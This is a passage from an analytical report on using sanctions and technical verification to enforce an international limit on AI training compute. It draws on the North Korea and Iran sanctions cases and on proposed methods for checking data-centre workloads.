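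Walentek and colleagues also expected threats to work better between countries with close diplomatic ties, because the target could more easily judge whether the sender was serious. They measured closeness by the number of alliances needed to link the two countries. They expected threats from democracies to work better too, since voters might punish a leader for bluffing. Neither factor clearly predicted which threats would succeed, but threats did better relative to imposed sanctions when the two countries were allies, and when the sender was a democracy. Rivals such as the United States and China should therefore expect less from threats alone.

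Friendship may also matter because allies expect fewer conflicts with the sender. In Drezner's account of his earlier work, a target that expects more conflicts worries that any concession will weaken it in the next one. If so, the two governments that would run the MIRI agreement would find it harder to win concessions from each other than from their allies.

The evidence on regime type is mixed. Felbermayr and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Caetano and colleagues, which found that more democratic, more equal and less politically stable targets were more likely to comply. Autocrats can often shift the harm from sanctions onto other people. Pape points out that sanctions on Rhodesia lowered the incomes of black workers while white living standards rose. But Walentek and colleagues describe the counterargument that citizens of a democracy may rally around a government they elected.

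Researchers agree more widely that the size of the demand matters. A loss large enough to make a government free a prisoner may be far too small to make it stop a war. In the research that Felbermayr and colleagues review, sanctions over human rights succeed more often than those meant to change a regime or settle a territorial dispute.

Sanctions imposed by several countries succeed more often than those imposed by one. Under Morgan and colleagues' strict definition of success, 51% of multilateral efforts succeeded, compared with 31% of unilateral ones. Part of the difference may be because coalitions form more easily around reasonable demands on weak targets.

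### Heavy damage, few concessions

Economists and political scientists used to disagree about whether sanctions worked, partly because economists measured damage. Felbermayr and colleagues describe a broad consensus that sanctions do large and often lasting harm to a target's growth, trade and foreign investment, usually at little cost to the sender. In 2015, Matthias Neuenkirch and Florian Neumeier estimated that UN sanctions reduced a target's annual growth in income per person by 2.3 to 3.5 percentage points, and American sanctions by 0.5 to 0.9 points.

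The link from damage to concessions is much weaker. In the 2007 edition of the Hufbauer study, targets lost about twice as much income when sanctions succeeded as when they failed. Pape recoded the cases in the 1990 edition and found no statistically significant relationship between damage and success. He set the threshold for high damage at 4.6% of national income, the level most favourable to finding a relationship. With doubtful cases counted as successes, sanctions succeeded in 25% of the high-damage cases and 6% of the others. But the high-damage group contained only eight cases, and a threshold of 5.2% would have left it with no successes.

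Individual cases vary even more. By Pape's account, sanctions cut Iraq's national income by 48% for more than five years, but its government did not yield. Nine of the 40 successes in the 1990 edition cost the target nothing or a negligible amount. In some of those cases the demand was easy to meet, and in others the threat of sanctions was enough.

Comparing damage with outcomes also understates the effect of extra pressure, because senders tend to save their harshest sanctions for the targets least likely to concede. Walentek and colleagues' finding that threats of more damaging sanctions succeed more often is some evidence that damage matters, at least before the two sides commit to their positions.

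### A base rate for a prized programme

A government that has started a forbidden training run because it expects a decisive military advantage would be unusually hard to sway with sanctions. No dataset contains many demands comparable to stopping such a run. The 1990 edition of the Hufbauer study classed nuclear non-proliferation, like human rights, as a modest policy change. The Global Sanctions Database has nine categories of objective, but none specifically for weapons programmes. Morgan and colleagues have a code for weapons proliferation, but their overall rates combine those cases with trade disputes.

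The closest available comparison is probably the 20 attempts at other major policy changes in the 1990 edition. Hufbauer and his co-authors counted five successes, or 25%. Pape counted only one, Nepal, or 5%, and he questioned how much sanctions contributed to it. The UN coercion rate of 10% falls between them. About 10% is therefore a reasonable starting estimate for a determined government that has already ignored a threat, though anything from 5% to 25% is defensible.

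The estimate should be higher for a small country that depends on the sender for trade or protection, as South Korea did when it gave up its reprocessing plant, and near the bottom of the range for a great power with its own chips and willing trading partners. It should also be higher for a government that has not yet committed itself to a forbidden training run, but the data can't show how much higher because successful deterrence leaves little evidence.

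The 20 cases are not a random sample, and even if they were, one success among them would be compatible with a true success rate anywhere from almost zero to about 25%. The data are good enough to reject a plan that assumes sanctions will usually stop a determined violator, but not to distinguish a 5% chance of success from a 15% one.

All of these rates also include slow concessions. In the data from Morgan and colleagues, half of the cases with known end dates lasted more than a year. In the eight cases that Pape judged successful or unclear, the target took an average of 14 months to give in. A violator with a large cluster could finish its training run within weeks, so some of the concessions counted in that 10% would have come too late to stop such a run.

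## What North Korea and Iran did under rising sanctions

North Korea and Iran have faced the longest campaigns of rising sanctions against nuclear programmes. North Korea built an arsenal anyway. Iran accepted strict limits in a 2015 deal but began to exceed them in 2019, a year after the United States left the deal and started to reimpose its sanctions. Both governments valued their programmes highly and had already ignored threats, so they are the closest precedents for a state that has started a forbidden training run, although developing a bomb takes far longer than a training run.

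### North Korea's ladder, 2006 to 2017

In July 2006, after a series of missile launches, the UN Security Council called on North Korea to suspend its missile programme. North Korea tested a nuclear device that October. The Council then adopted nine major sanctions resolutions in eleven years, all unanimously, by the count of the Arms Control Association, an American research and advocacy group. (An ICBM is an intercontinental ballistic missile, which could reach the United States.)

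| Test or launch | Resolution | Main new measures | What North Korea did next |
|---|---|---|---|
| First nuclear test, 9 October 2006 | 1718, 14 October 2006 | Bans on heavy weapons, weapons technology and luxury goods; asset freezes | Returned to talks, shut its reactor in 2007, tested again in 2009 |
| Second nuclear test, 25 May 2009 | 1874, 12 June 2009 | Ban on nearly all arms exports; power to inspect cargo | Fired more missiles, revealed a uranium enrichment plant in 2010 |
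| Satellite launch, 12 December 2012 | 2087, 22 January 2013 | More blacklisted people and companies; clearer power to seize cargo | Third nuclear test, three weeks later |
| Third nuclear test, 12 February 2013 | 2094, 7 March 2013 | Limits on banking and bulk cash; more banned technology | Announced that it would restart its plutonium reactor |
| Fourth nuclear test and a satellite launch, early 2016 | 2270, 2 March 2016 | Inspection of all cargo; ban on aviation fuel; first limits on coal exports | Fifth nuclear test |
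| Fifth nuclear test, 9 September 2016 | 2321, 30 November 2016 | Cap on coal exports; ban on copper, nickel, silver and zinc exports | First ICBM tests |
| Two ICBM tests, July 2017 | 2371, 5 August 2017 | Full ban on coal, iron, lead and seafood exports | Sixth nuclear test |
| Sixth nuclear test, 3 September 2017 | 2375, 11 September 2017 | Ban on textile exports; refined oil imports capped at 2 million barrels a year | Another ICBM launch |
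| ICBM launch, 29 November 2017 | 2397, 22 December 2017 | Refined oil cap cut to 500,000 barrels; ban on food and machinery exports; workers abroad to go home within two years | Paused nuclear and ICBM tests, opened talks |

The early sanctions barely affected ordinary trade. Haggard and Noland (2016) note in *Hard Target* that China first accepted limits on North Korea's commercial exports in March 2016. By then North Korea had carried out four nuclear tests. Over the next 22 months the UN Security Council banned or capped most of what the country sold abroad.

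North Korea often responded to sanctions by escalating. In April 2009 it left the six-party talks on its nuclear programme and stopped cooperating with inspectors after the Council condemned a satellite launch and decided to blacklist more companies, according to Open Nuclear Network's *UN Security Council Sanctions on the DPRK*. It tested its second nuclear device six weeks later. After Resolution 2094 it threatened a pre-emptive nuclear strike and withdrew its workers from the Kaesong Industrial Complex, a joint factory zone with South Korea that earned it foreign currency. This sequence doesn't prove that sanctions provoked the tests, because a government testing on its own schedule would also have followed each resolution with another test.

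The 2018 pause is equally hard to interpret. It followed the heaviest sanctions and American threats of war, but Kim Jong Un had also declared the country's nuclear force complete on the day of the November launch.

### Who bore the cost

South Korea's central bank estimates that North Korean exports fell from about $2.8 billion in 2016 to $240 million in 2018, and that the economy shrank by 3.5% in 2017 and 4.1% in 2018. North Korea publishes few statistics, so economists also measure the damage from night-time satellite images. *The Economic Costs of Trade Sanctions*, by Kim, Kim and colleagues, found that lights dimmed sharply in the regions most exposed to the bans, and that import restrictions raised market prices. Moon's *Dark North Korea* cites Kim Daul's estimate that night-time light declined by about 5.4% a year after 2017.

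Sanctions hurt some parts of North Korea more than others. *Are economic sanctions against North Korea effective?* (2021) compared 25 cities and found that growth in night-time light slowed most in coal-mining towns and in inland cities with little industry, and only slightly in Pyongyang and along the Chinese border. *International Isolation and Regional Inequality* (Lee, 2016) had found a similar pattern under earlier, lighter sanctions, when the capital and the trade hubs near China grew brighter relative to the rest of the country. The officials and officers whose support Kim needs live mainly in Pyongyang, so they avoided much of the harm.

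The losses did not stop the weapons programme either. In mid-2006 the analysts David Albright and Paul Brannan estimated that North Korea had separated enough plutonium for 4 to 13 weapons. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute put the arsenal at 10 to 20 warheads in January 2017 and at about 50 in January 2025, with enough material for up to 40 more. These estimates are rough, and the first is of potential rather than finished weapons, but most of the growth probably came after the Council imposed its harshest sanctions.

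### Four attempts at a bargain

In 1994 North Korea agreed to freeze its plutonium production. In return, the United States promised to arrange two modern power reactors, of a type less suited to making bomb material, and 500,000 tonnes of fuel oil a year until they were ready. Inspectors confirmed the freeze for eight years. The reactors were due in 2003, but builders poured the first concrete only in August 2002. That October, American officials accused North Korea of secretly enriching uranium. The United States and its partners stopped the oil shipments, and North Korea expelled the inspectors and left the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

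On 19 September 2005, at the six-party talks with China, Japan, Russia, South Korea and the United States, North Korea promised to abandon all its nuclear weapons. Four days earlier, the US Treasury had named Banco Delta Asia, a small bank in Macau, as a money-laundering concern. Macau froze about $25 million in North Korean accounts, and banks elsewhere dropped North Korean customers rather than risk their own access to dollars. North Korea boycotted the talks for more than a year and carried out its first nuclear test during the boycott.

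Advocates of financial pressure regard the freeze as a success, because North Korea returned to the talks and made the money's release a condition of progress. Haggard and Noland are more doubtful, since North Korea returned only after testing a bomb, and the other governments had to release the funds and offer further incentives. Commercial banks refused to handle the money, so it reached North Korea only in June 2007, through the Federal Reserve Bank of New York and a Russian bank. North Korea then shut down its reactor, but the talks collapsed in late 2008 in a dispute over verification.

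In February 2012 North Korea agreed to pause nuclear tests, long-range launches and enrichment at its main site in exchange for food aid. Within weeks it announced a satellite launch, and the deal collapsed. Haggard and Noland consider this important evidence against the view that a more generous American approach would have worked, because the deal required nothing irreversible.

When Donald Trump and Kim Jong Un met in Hanoi in February 2019, Kim offered to dismantle Yongbyon, North Korea's main nuclear complex. In return, his foreign minister said, North Korea wanted relief from the parts of five UN resolutions, passed in 2016 and 2017, that hurt the civilian economy. Trump refused because North Korea had other nuclear sites and would have kept its weapons.

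This request is the best available evidence of how much the sanctions mattered to Pyongyang. Kim didn't ask for relief from the earlier resolutions, which suggests that a decade of bans on weapons and luxury goods had mattered much less than two years of bans on exports. If his offer was sincere, he valued relief at least as much as Yongbyon. He did not offer the weapons he had already built, apparently because he valued them more than relief, though he may also have doubted that any relief would last.

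### A hard target

Haggard and Noland call North Korea a "hard target" because its government can shift the hardship caused by sanctions onto people who have no power to remove that government. They estimate that a famine in the 1990s killed between 600,000 and a million people, or 3% to 5% of the population. The government survived, and they doubt that other countries could agree on sanctions nearly as damaging. In Pfledderer's *Stephan Haggard hones in on ‘Hard Target’*, Haggard also says that having a large trading partner such as China makes a country less exposed to sanctions.

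Sanctions also made China more important to North Korea. When Japan, South Korea or the United States restricted trade, North Korean business moved to whichever country attached the fewest conditions. China feared North Korea's collapse more than its weapons, so it voted for the UN resolutions but enforced them loosely.

Rewards did little better, partly because North Korea's leadership wanted only those it could control. In 1997, during the famine, the country hosted a mission from the International Monetary Fund. North Korean officials lost interest when they learned that they would have to provide more data and would not receive money immediately.

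The order of aid and disarmament also caused trouble, because whichever side got what it wanted first would have little reason to keep its part of the bargain. The negotiators therefore divided each bargain into small simultaneous exchanges, which were safer for both sides but always left disarmament many exchanges away.

This account may overstate how much room outsiders had to bargain. In *A Roundtable Review of Hard Target* (Hastings, Gray and Rinna, 2018), Justin Hastings asks whether North Korea was willing to give up its weapons at any time after 2001. If it never was, better sanctions or better offers could at most have slowed the programme. Kevin Gray adds that the book's survey of Chinese firms dates from 2007, and that a later survey found business conditions improving. This weakens the case that trade changed nothing inside North Korea, but it doesn't show that trade made the government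 more willing to disarm.

### How enforcement decayed

Resolution 2397 committed the Security Council to further restrict oil supplies to North Korea if the country launched another ICBM. North Korea launched one in March 2022. That May, 13 of the Council's 15 members voted to lower the cap on oil, but China and Russia vetoed it. The Council had agreed to this step more than four years earlier, but imposing it still required a new vote.

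In March 2024 Russia vetoed the renewal of the UN panel of experts that had investigated violations of the North Korea sanctions since 2009. The panel closed at the end of April, and the UN lost its main source of evidence about who was breaking the sanctions. The sanctions remain in force because they have no expiry date, and Russia can't lift them alone because the United States could veto that.

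Eleven countries, including the United States, South Korea and Japan, then formed a replacement, the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team, outside the UN and beyond Russia's veto. Its report *The DPRK’s Use of Overseas Labour to Violate and Evade UN Sanctions* (2026) estimates that 35,600 to 101,280 North Koreans were working in at least 17 countries, years after the deadline for sending them home. They earned their government $450 million to $800 million in 2025, more than the country's recorded exports in 2018. The government takes 80% to 90% of their wages.

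China hosts most of the workers, an estimated 20,000 to 70,000. Another 15,000 to 30,000 are in Russia, where some build military drones and many hold student visas. Even with intelligence from eleven governments, the team's highest estimate of the total is almost three times its lowest. All eleven governments support the sanctions, so China and Russia can dismiss the team's findings more easily than those of a UN panel. North Korea's foreign ministry accused the team of fabricating the report, according to Daily Maverick's *North Korea says new sanctions cannot block development, KCNA reports* (2026).

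Theft brings in even more. Before it closed, the UN panel was investigating 58 suspected North Korean cyberattacks on cryptocurrency companies between 2017 and 2023 that netted about $3 billion. In February 2025 hackers stole another $1.5 billion from the exchange Bybit, and the FBI blamed North Korea.

North Korea has supplied shells, missiles and more than 10,000 troops for Russia's war in Ukraine since 2023. In 2024 Russia sent North Korea over a million barrels of refined oil, at least twice the UN cap, by the monitoring team's earlier estimate. Russia, a permanent member of the Security Council, had voted for the sanctions in 2017 and was openly breaking them in 2024. South Korea's central bank estimates that the North Korean economy grew by 3.1% in 2023 and 3.7% in 2024.

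### Iran's ladder and the 2015 deal

The Council imposed four rounds of sanctions on Iran between December 2006 and June 2010. They covered nuclear and missile goods, arms, and a list of banks and companies. Iran kept building centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, and went from a few hundred in 2006 to about 19,000 by 2013.

The heaviest measures against Iran came from outside the UN. At the end of 2011 the United States threatened to cut off foreign banks that dealt with Iran's central bank. In March 2012 SWIFT disconnected Iranian banks, and in July a European ban on Iranian oil took full effect. Haggard and Noland report that Iran's oil exports fell from 2.8 million barrels a day in July 2011 to under one million a year later, although China and several other countries kept buying. Iran's currency collapsed, which spread the damage across the population.

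American and Iranian officials held secret talks in March 2013 and reached an interim agreement that November. Under the final deal of July 2015, Iran cut its stock of enriched uranium by 98%, ran only about 5,000 centrifuges and accepted close inspection. In return, the other governments lifted their nuclear sanctions.

### Why Iran conceded

Haggard and Noland link the concession to the oil and banking measures, because Iran depended heavily on one export and the secret talks began just as the damage became clear. They also note that the supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, had approved the talks before the moderate Hassan Rouhani became president in August 2013. Rouhani's election therefore can't have prompted the talks, though it probably helped them succeed, since he had campaigned on ending the sanctions.

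Another explanation is that the United States asked for less. For years it had insisted that Iran stop enriching uranium altogether, but in the secret talks it signalled that it could accept a small programme. In 2005 Iran had proposed an initial limit of 3,000 centrifuges, and European negotiators had turned it down. The terms won by ten years of sanctions were more than a slight improvement on that offer, because the 2005 proposal was only a first step towards industrial-scale enrichment and the 2015 deal had much stricter inspections.

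The sanctions are the best explanation of why Iran negotiated seriously in 2013, and without the smaller American demand there would probably have been no deal. Some people credit the threat of force instead. Israel had threatened to bomb Iran's nuclear sites, assassins had killed several of its scientists, and the Stuxnet computer worm had destroyed about a thousand centrifuges, but Iran added centrifuges throughout this period.

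### After the United States left the deal

The years after 2018 offer a partial test of rising sanctions. In May 2018 Trump withdrew from the 2015 nuclear deal, although inspectors had repeatedly confirmed that Iran was complying. Within six months the United States had restored all the sanctions it had lifted, and it now demanded that Iran end all enrichment, limit its missiles and leave Syria. Iranian oil exports eventually fell below half a million barrels a day, less than in 2012. Iran waited a year, then exceeded the deal's limits step by step. By 2021 it was enriching uranium to 60% purity, not far from the 90% normally used in weapons.

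The same government now faced at least as much pressure, applied much faster, and refused to concede. The demand was larger, and the United States had just withdrawn relief that Iran had earned by complying. The comparison is imperfect because Iran could also wait for the next American election, and Chinese refiners later bought most of its oil at a discount. Still, it is evidence against the idea that speed and severity are enough to win concessions.

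Sanctions relief had disappointed Iran even before 2018. Many foreign banks stayed away because other American sanctions remained and the rules were unclear. The political scientist Nicholas Miller, writing for CNAS in 2019, advised governments to make relief prompt and meaningful, for example by offering export credits and clear legal guidance. He also suggested that they sometimes lift sanctions imposed over other disputes, so that a government gets a noticeable reward for restraining its nuclear programme.

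The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran kept vetoes from blocking the return of penalties. If any participant complained of a serious breach, the old UN sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Security Council voted to keep them suspended. Any permanent member could veto that vote, so Russia could not protect Iran. Britain, France and Germany used this "snapback" in August 2025, and the sanctions returned a month later. Russia and China called the move invalid and refused to enforce them. Snapback also made relief harder to deliver, because lifting the restored sanctions requires a new resolution from a still deeply divided Council (Arab News, *UN sanctions loom over US-Iran peace deal*, 2026).

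By then Israel and the United States had already bombed Iran's main enrichment sites at Natanz and Fordow and the nuclear complex at Isfahan, in June 2025. Before the strikes, international inspectors visited Iranian facilities almost daily. *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites* (Murphy, 2026) reports that they have had no access to the bombed sites since. The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked* reports that inspectors can't verify the location or condition of 440.9 kg of highly enriched uranium, enough for about ten bombs if Iran enriched it further. The strikes damaged the programme, but other governments now know much less about what remains.

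The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026, after indirect talks failed, and killed Ali Khamenei. In June, Trump and Iran's president signed a memorandum that promised an end to all sanctions, including those of the UN. *Fighting Mars U.S.-Iranian Pledges to End War, Restart Nuclear Talks* (Davenport, 2026) describes how the United States quickly licensed Iranian oil sales until 21 August, while Iran promised never to build nuclear weapons and agreed in principle to dilute its enriched uranium. The two sides left future enrichment for later talks. Fighting resumed within two weeks, and the August deadline for a full settlement passed without one.

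RUSI's *The Peace That Was Not One; The US-Iran Memorandum Risks Permanent Crisis* traces much of the difficulty to the order of concessions, since Washington wants nuclear limits before economic relief and Tehran wants the reverse. In November Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, asked what the point of an agreement would be if the other side broke it two months later, according to Hindustan Times' *US-Iran nuclear talks hit deadlock over enriched uranium stockpile, military escalation feared*. On 5 December, while American ships were blockading Iranian ports, he conceded that sanctions had done harm but called them "a cost to pay for our sovereignty", according to The Times of Israel's *Iran’s FM acknowledges costly impact of US sanctions but shows no sign of backing down*.

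### The countries that stopped early or never started

Brown University's Nicholas Miller thinks that cases like these give a misleading picture of sanctions. In *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2014), he argues that since the late 1970s sanctions have failed to stop nuclear weapons programmes already under way but have deterred other states from starting them. According to Miller, nearly a dozen countries began programmes between 1960 and 1980, and only a couple had done so since. He attributes much of the change to an American policy, launched in 1976, of making military and economic support conditional on not seeking the bomb. The more a country depended on the United States, the more likely it was to abstain.

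South Korea had planned to buy a reprocessing plant from France to extract plutonium. In 1975 American officials warned that the purchase could lose it loans for a power reactor and damage the alliance that protected it from the North. South Korea cancelled the purchase early in 1976. Taiwan gave up similar work under American pressure in 1977, then tried again in secret. After a Taiwanese nuclear scientist defected in 1988, the United States made Taiwan shut down the research reactor involved.

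Both countries had already started nuclear programmes, so they are better evidence that dependence matters than that countries can be deterred from starting. They also relied on American protection, which reduced their need for a bomb and gave Washington something to withdraw. Miller's statistics can't fully separate these two effects, and other causes, including the Non-Proliferation Treaty and tighter controls on nuclear exports, may also have reduced the number of new programmes.

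The threat of sanctions against Pakistan was less convincing. The United States cut off aid in 1979, resumed it when it needed Pakistan's help against the Soviet Union in Afghanistan, and cut it again in 1990. Pakistan tested nuclear weapons in 1998. A compute coalition would also be tempted to ease sanctions whenever it needed a violator's help with something else.

Most countries depend on foreign suppliers for advanced chips, much as South Korea and Taiwan depended on American protection. The prospect of losing that supply could therefore deter them from starting a forbidden project.

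### How much was due to moving slowly

Sanctions on North Korea tightened slowly mainly because the governments imposing them disagreed. Each resolution went about as far as China would accept at the time. An export ban in 2006 would also have done less damage than a later one, because North Korea's coal trade with China took off only after 2009. The United States could have threatened large Chinese banks as it had threatened Banco Delta Asia, but China fiercely opposed this and the United States mostly held back.

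Gray observes that North Korea had several features that Hufbauer and colleagues associate with failed sanctions: it was a hostile autocracy, the demand was very large, and the pressure rose gradually. Any one of these might have defeated the sanctions, so the case can't show what gradual pressure did by itself. The stakes were extreme for the regime, whose officials often cite Iraq and Libya, where rulers without nuclear weapons were overthrown and killed.

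The harm from waiting is easier to see in Iran. During five years of mostly light sanctions, Iran built thousands of centrifuges, which gave it much more to bargain with by 2013. But imposing heavier sanctions sooner would have been difficult because oil was expensive for much of that time. Even the 2011 American law allowed oil sanctions to take effect only if other producers could replace the lost supply. The breakdown after 2018 can't be blamed on gradual pressure, because the United States restored its sanctions quickly and in full.

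Both programmes also became harder to reverse as they advanced. Kim was willing to trade a nuclear complex but not finished weapons, and Iran, which had not yet built a bomb, gave up centrifuges and uranium. A government with a half-finished training run might likewise accept a deal that it would reject once it had a working model.

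## Telling forbidden training from permitted use of the same chips

When Iran exceeded the limits of its nuclear deal, inspectors could prove it by weighing its uranium and measuring how enriched it was. There is not yet an equally clear test for a data centre, where the same chips can run a permitted model for customers one day and train a forbidden one the next. If other governments can't tell these uses apart, they will struggle to justify a penalty, and a government that obeys the limit can't be sure it will avoid one.

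### Why some technologies are easier to limit

Nearly every weapon has a civilian counterpart, yet states have managed to limit some of these dual-use technologies and not others. In *Dual Use Deception*, the political scientists Vaynman and Volpe (2023) explain the difference with two properties. One is distinguishability, which is how easily an observer can tell military use from civilian use. It depends on what the technology looks like, how states develop and deploy it, and how fast they could convert it. A battleship has heavy guns and armour that no cargo ship carries, while a military drone may be the same machine as a commercial one. The harder the two uses are to tell apart, the more monitoring an agreement needs.

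Integration is how widely a country's armed forces and economy use a technology. The more widely they use it, the more an inspection may reveal. An inspector looking for armed models at a drone factory may also learn how the country makes its other drones, and which buildings to bomb in a war. Inspecting a nuclear plant reveals little about the country's tanks or aircraft.

The theory builds on *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020), in which Andrew Coe and Vaynman argued that an agreement needs enough transparency to expose cheating, but not so much that it endangers the inspected country. Suppose a rival will trust a country only if inspectors see 60% of its military sites, but the country becomes vulnerable to attack once they see 40%. No level of inspection satisfies both governments, even if both would rather stop arming. If better satellites meant that inspectors needed to see only 30%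 of the sites, the two governments could make a deal. Coe and Vaynman found this problem in Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War, among the great powers between the world wars, and in the Cold War.

Vaynman and Volpe coded 24 technologies that states have used as weapons or to carry weapons. Five changed category over time, so there are 29 cases in total.

| Distinguishability | Integration | Cases | What happened |
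|---|---|---|---|
| High | Low | Long-range rockets since 1970; space technology until 1970 | Agreements, with few monitoring problems |
| Low | Low | Nuclear and chemical technology; hypersonic vehicles; rockets until 1970; biotechnology until 1953; firearms until 1840 | Narrow or closely inspected agreements on nuclear, chemical and biological weapons; none on the rest |
| High | High | Aircraft, helicopters, airships, air defence, armoured vehicles, artillery, cruise missiles, explosives, lasers, machine guns, railcars, ships, submarines, torpedoes, early drones, modern firearms | Many agreements, which states checked through their own intelligence or restricted inspections |
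| Low | High | Cyber weapons; motor vehicles; drones since 2006; biotechnology since 1953; space technology since 1970 | Only the Biological Weapons Convention, which has major verification problems |

Chemicals are hard to place in the table because chemical weapons had a narrow military role but the chemical industry supplies much of the economy. Companies therefore pressed for limits on inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention to protect their trade secrets.

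### Satellites and nuclear plants

In the 1960s, American intelligence thought it would be extremely difficult to hide a bomb in orbit. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 banned such weapons without providing for inspections in orbit. By the late 1970s, a spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also wreck it. Soviet negotiators repeatedly asked to count the American Space Shuttle as an anti-satellite weapon, and the Americans refused. Both countries' armed forces and many businesses had also come to depend on satellites. In 1984, the Reagan administration told Congress that nobody could verify a full ban on anti-satellite weapons, and that inspections might disclose too much. Three rounds of talks between 1978 and 1989 failed.

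Civilian and military uses of nuclear technology were no easier to tell apart. A plant that enriches uranium for power stations can also enrich it for bombs, and satellite photographs can't establish which it is doing. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 therefore let countries without nuclear weapons enrich uranium as long as they accepted inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency. West German officials worried in 1967 that inspectors would steal industrial secrets, but they did not say that inspections posed any military risk beyond the nuclear programme. They also saw inspections as a way to show Moscow that West Germany was not building a bomb.

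Hostility between the superpowers can't fully explain the failure in space, because they signed a missile treaty in 1979 and another, with intrusive inspections, in 1987. Other explanations are harder to rule out. Vaynman and Volpe judged both properties themselves, and a government that doesn't want a limit has a reason to say that nobody could verify it.

### The case against limits on AI

Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to have low distinguishability and high integration, which they call a "dead zone" for arms control. Any difference between military and civilian systems would lie deep in the code, which governments would hesitate to show a rival when similar systems run much of their army and economy. They classify semiconductors and high-performance computers the same way, but leave them out of the 24 because they are not weapons. They warn that including such technologies would overstate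 their case, since states have had little reason to limit them. Their prediction about AI is therefore an extrapolation.

The closest precedent for chips may be German machine tools. After the First World War, Allied inspectors had to separate general machinery from machinery for making weapons, in a country with 7,000 factories that might hold either. Many machines could do both jobs, and the firm Rheinmetall made artillery while claiming to do railway work. The inspectors had to keep making surprise visits. Germany put up with them because it had lost the war, and neither the United States nor China would accept a compute treaty on those terms.

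Vaynman and Volpe suggest limiting what states do with AI rather than what they possess. Governments could, for instance, forbid AI-run attacks on power grids without asking who trained which model. Nobody would need to inspect a data centre, but other states could respond only after the damage. Responding late may be tolerable for a cyberattack, but it would not satisfy MIRI, which wants to prevent anyone from ever building a superintelligence.

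In *Enemies in Agreement* (2026), Vaynman argues that a change of leader or social unrest can also make a difficult arms control agreement possible, by making rivals less certain about each other. Rivals that relied on informal understandings then hedge with a lightly monitored agreement, while those that expected deception take a calculated risk on an intensively verified one. The United States and China have no settled understanding about the size of training runs, so a compute limit between them would probably need intensive verification.

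### Counting operations instead of judging purpose

A compute ceiling avoids part of this problem because it applies to military and civilian models alike, so inspectors need to know how many operations went into a model but not its intended use. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes a method called compute accounting, in which inspectors work out how much computation a declared site could have done, then check that permitted work accounts for nearly all of it.

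How much of a site's computing inspectors must account for depends on the ceiling. At 40% of their rated speed, 10,000 H100s can do about 10^25 FLOP in 30 days, so inspectors would have to account for more than 90% of that to rule out a hidden run of 10^24 FLOP. At the same speed, 100,000 H100s can do 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP in a year. A run of 10^24 FLOP would use less than 0.1% of that, and a power meter is unlikely to be accurate enough to reveal it. A hidden run of 10^27 FLOP at the same site would use almost 80% of its capacity for the year and would be hard to miss.

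Baker and colleagues designed their methods for thousands of chips working for several months. Five thousand H100s can do 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP in 90 days, which is 16 times MIRI's ceiling, so the methods suit the higher proposed ceilings much better than the lowest.

The simplest check is to count the chips. Inspectors compare serial numbers with a register and install cameras to check that nobody adds or removes hardware. Scher and Thiergart think governments could start counting within a year (*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, 2024). If a treaty limited how many chips a country could own, rather than how it used them, inspectors would not need to examine the work at declared sites. But this would restrict harmless uses as much as forbidden ones.

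*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes using network equipment to record a short digital fingerprint of all data that enters or leaves a data centre. The operator would later have to show that its declared work matches the fingerprints, which would test whether the declaration is true. Inspectors would still have to decide whether the work was allowed.

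Inspectors could also restrict the network connections between chips. Chips that train a model together must constantly exchange large updates, while chips running a model to answer text questions send very little. Scher and Thiergart suggest dividing a data centre into groups of, say, 128 chips, with fast connections inside each group and slow ones between groups. Inspectors could check the cables without seeing any code. The limits might hamper services that handle images or video, and they would not be enough to enforce a low cap on training compute, because 128 H100s alone could reach 10^24 FLOP in about 226 days.

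Training and serving also draw electric current in different patterns, which can help distinguish them. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) recorded the current of one Nvidia H200 chip and trained a detector on permitted work so that it would flag anything unfamiliar. The detector flagged at least 99.9% of the training periods, including disguised ones. But Kimpson did not test an operator who adapts to the detector, and the detector can fail silently if the recordings of permitted work are corrupt. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* said in April 2026 that nobody had systematically tested such methods against deliberate disguise, but Kimpson describes two other 2026 studies that did. In one of them, detection fell to 43% against one disguise.

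An operator might also invent harmless work to explain hours it spent on something else. To catch this, inspectors could rerun random segments of the declared work on a computer that both sides trust and check whether the results match. The operator would have to save copies of the model along the way, and the trusted computer would need the operator's code and data, which governments may come to guard as closely as the location of nuclear weapons.

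### Can inspectors check without seeing too much?

Some chips already have a feature called confidential computing, which lets two parties run an agreed program on secret data and see only the answer, which could be as short as "under the limit". *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues) combines this with a neutral data centre that rival governments would build and guard together. If the system worked, inspectors would learn whether a country had complied and almost nothing else. Integration would then be a much smaller obstacle, because it wouldn't matter how many secrets passed through the same chips.

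The hardware is not secure enough for that yet. Baker and colleagues list several cases in which researchers with little money broke the security features of leading companies' chips. In one, a graduate student defeated an Intel security module with a laptop. Manufacturers usually can't repair such flaws in chips they have already sold. Replacing 4 million H100s, at $30,000 each, would cost $120 billion.

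Harack and colleagues judged in July 2025 that governments could not yet verify compliance with rules on data-centre computation, but could after about five years of serious effort. Baker and colleagues wrote that many of the necessary technologies had not been built or stress-tested. The 2026 work on fingerprints and electric current is progress on individual parts of a verification system, but it doesn't show that a complete system would work in a large data centre belonging to a hostile state.

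Scher and Thiergart are more hopeful about the near term, because people can often substitute for missing technology. Koopmanschap and Barten propose giving inspectors continuous access to the chips at first and switching off any hardware the inspectors can't verify. This would probably work if governments agreed to it. But, as Vaynman and Volpe predicted, a government that would admit foreign inspectors to a commercial data centre might refuse them at one that its intelligence service uses. Harack and colleagues recommend keeping AI facilities away from other sensitive equipment, so that inspectors see less of it. Governments could start now, long before they agree on a limit.

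### Where counting gets difficult

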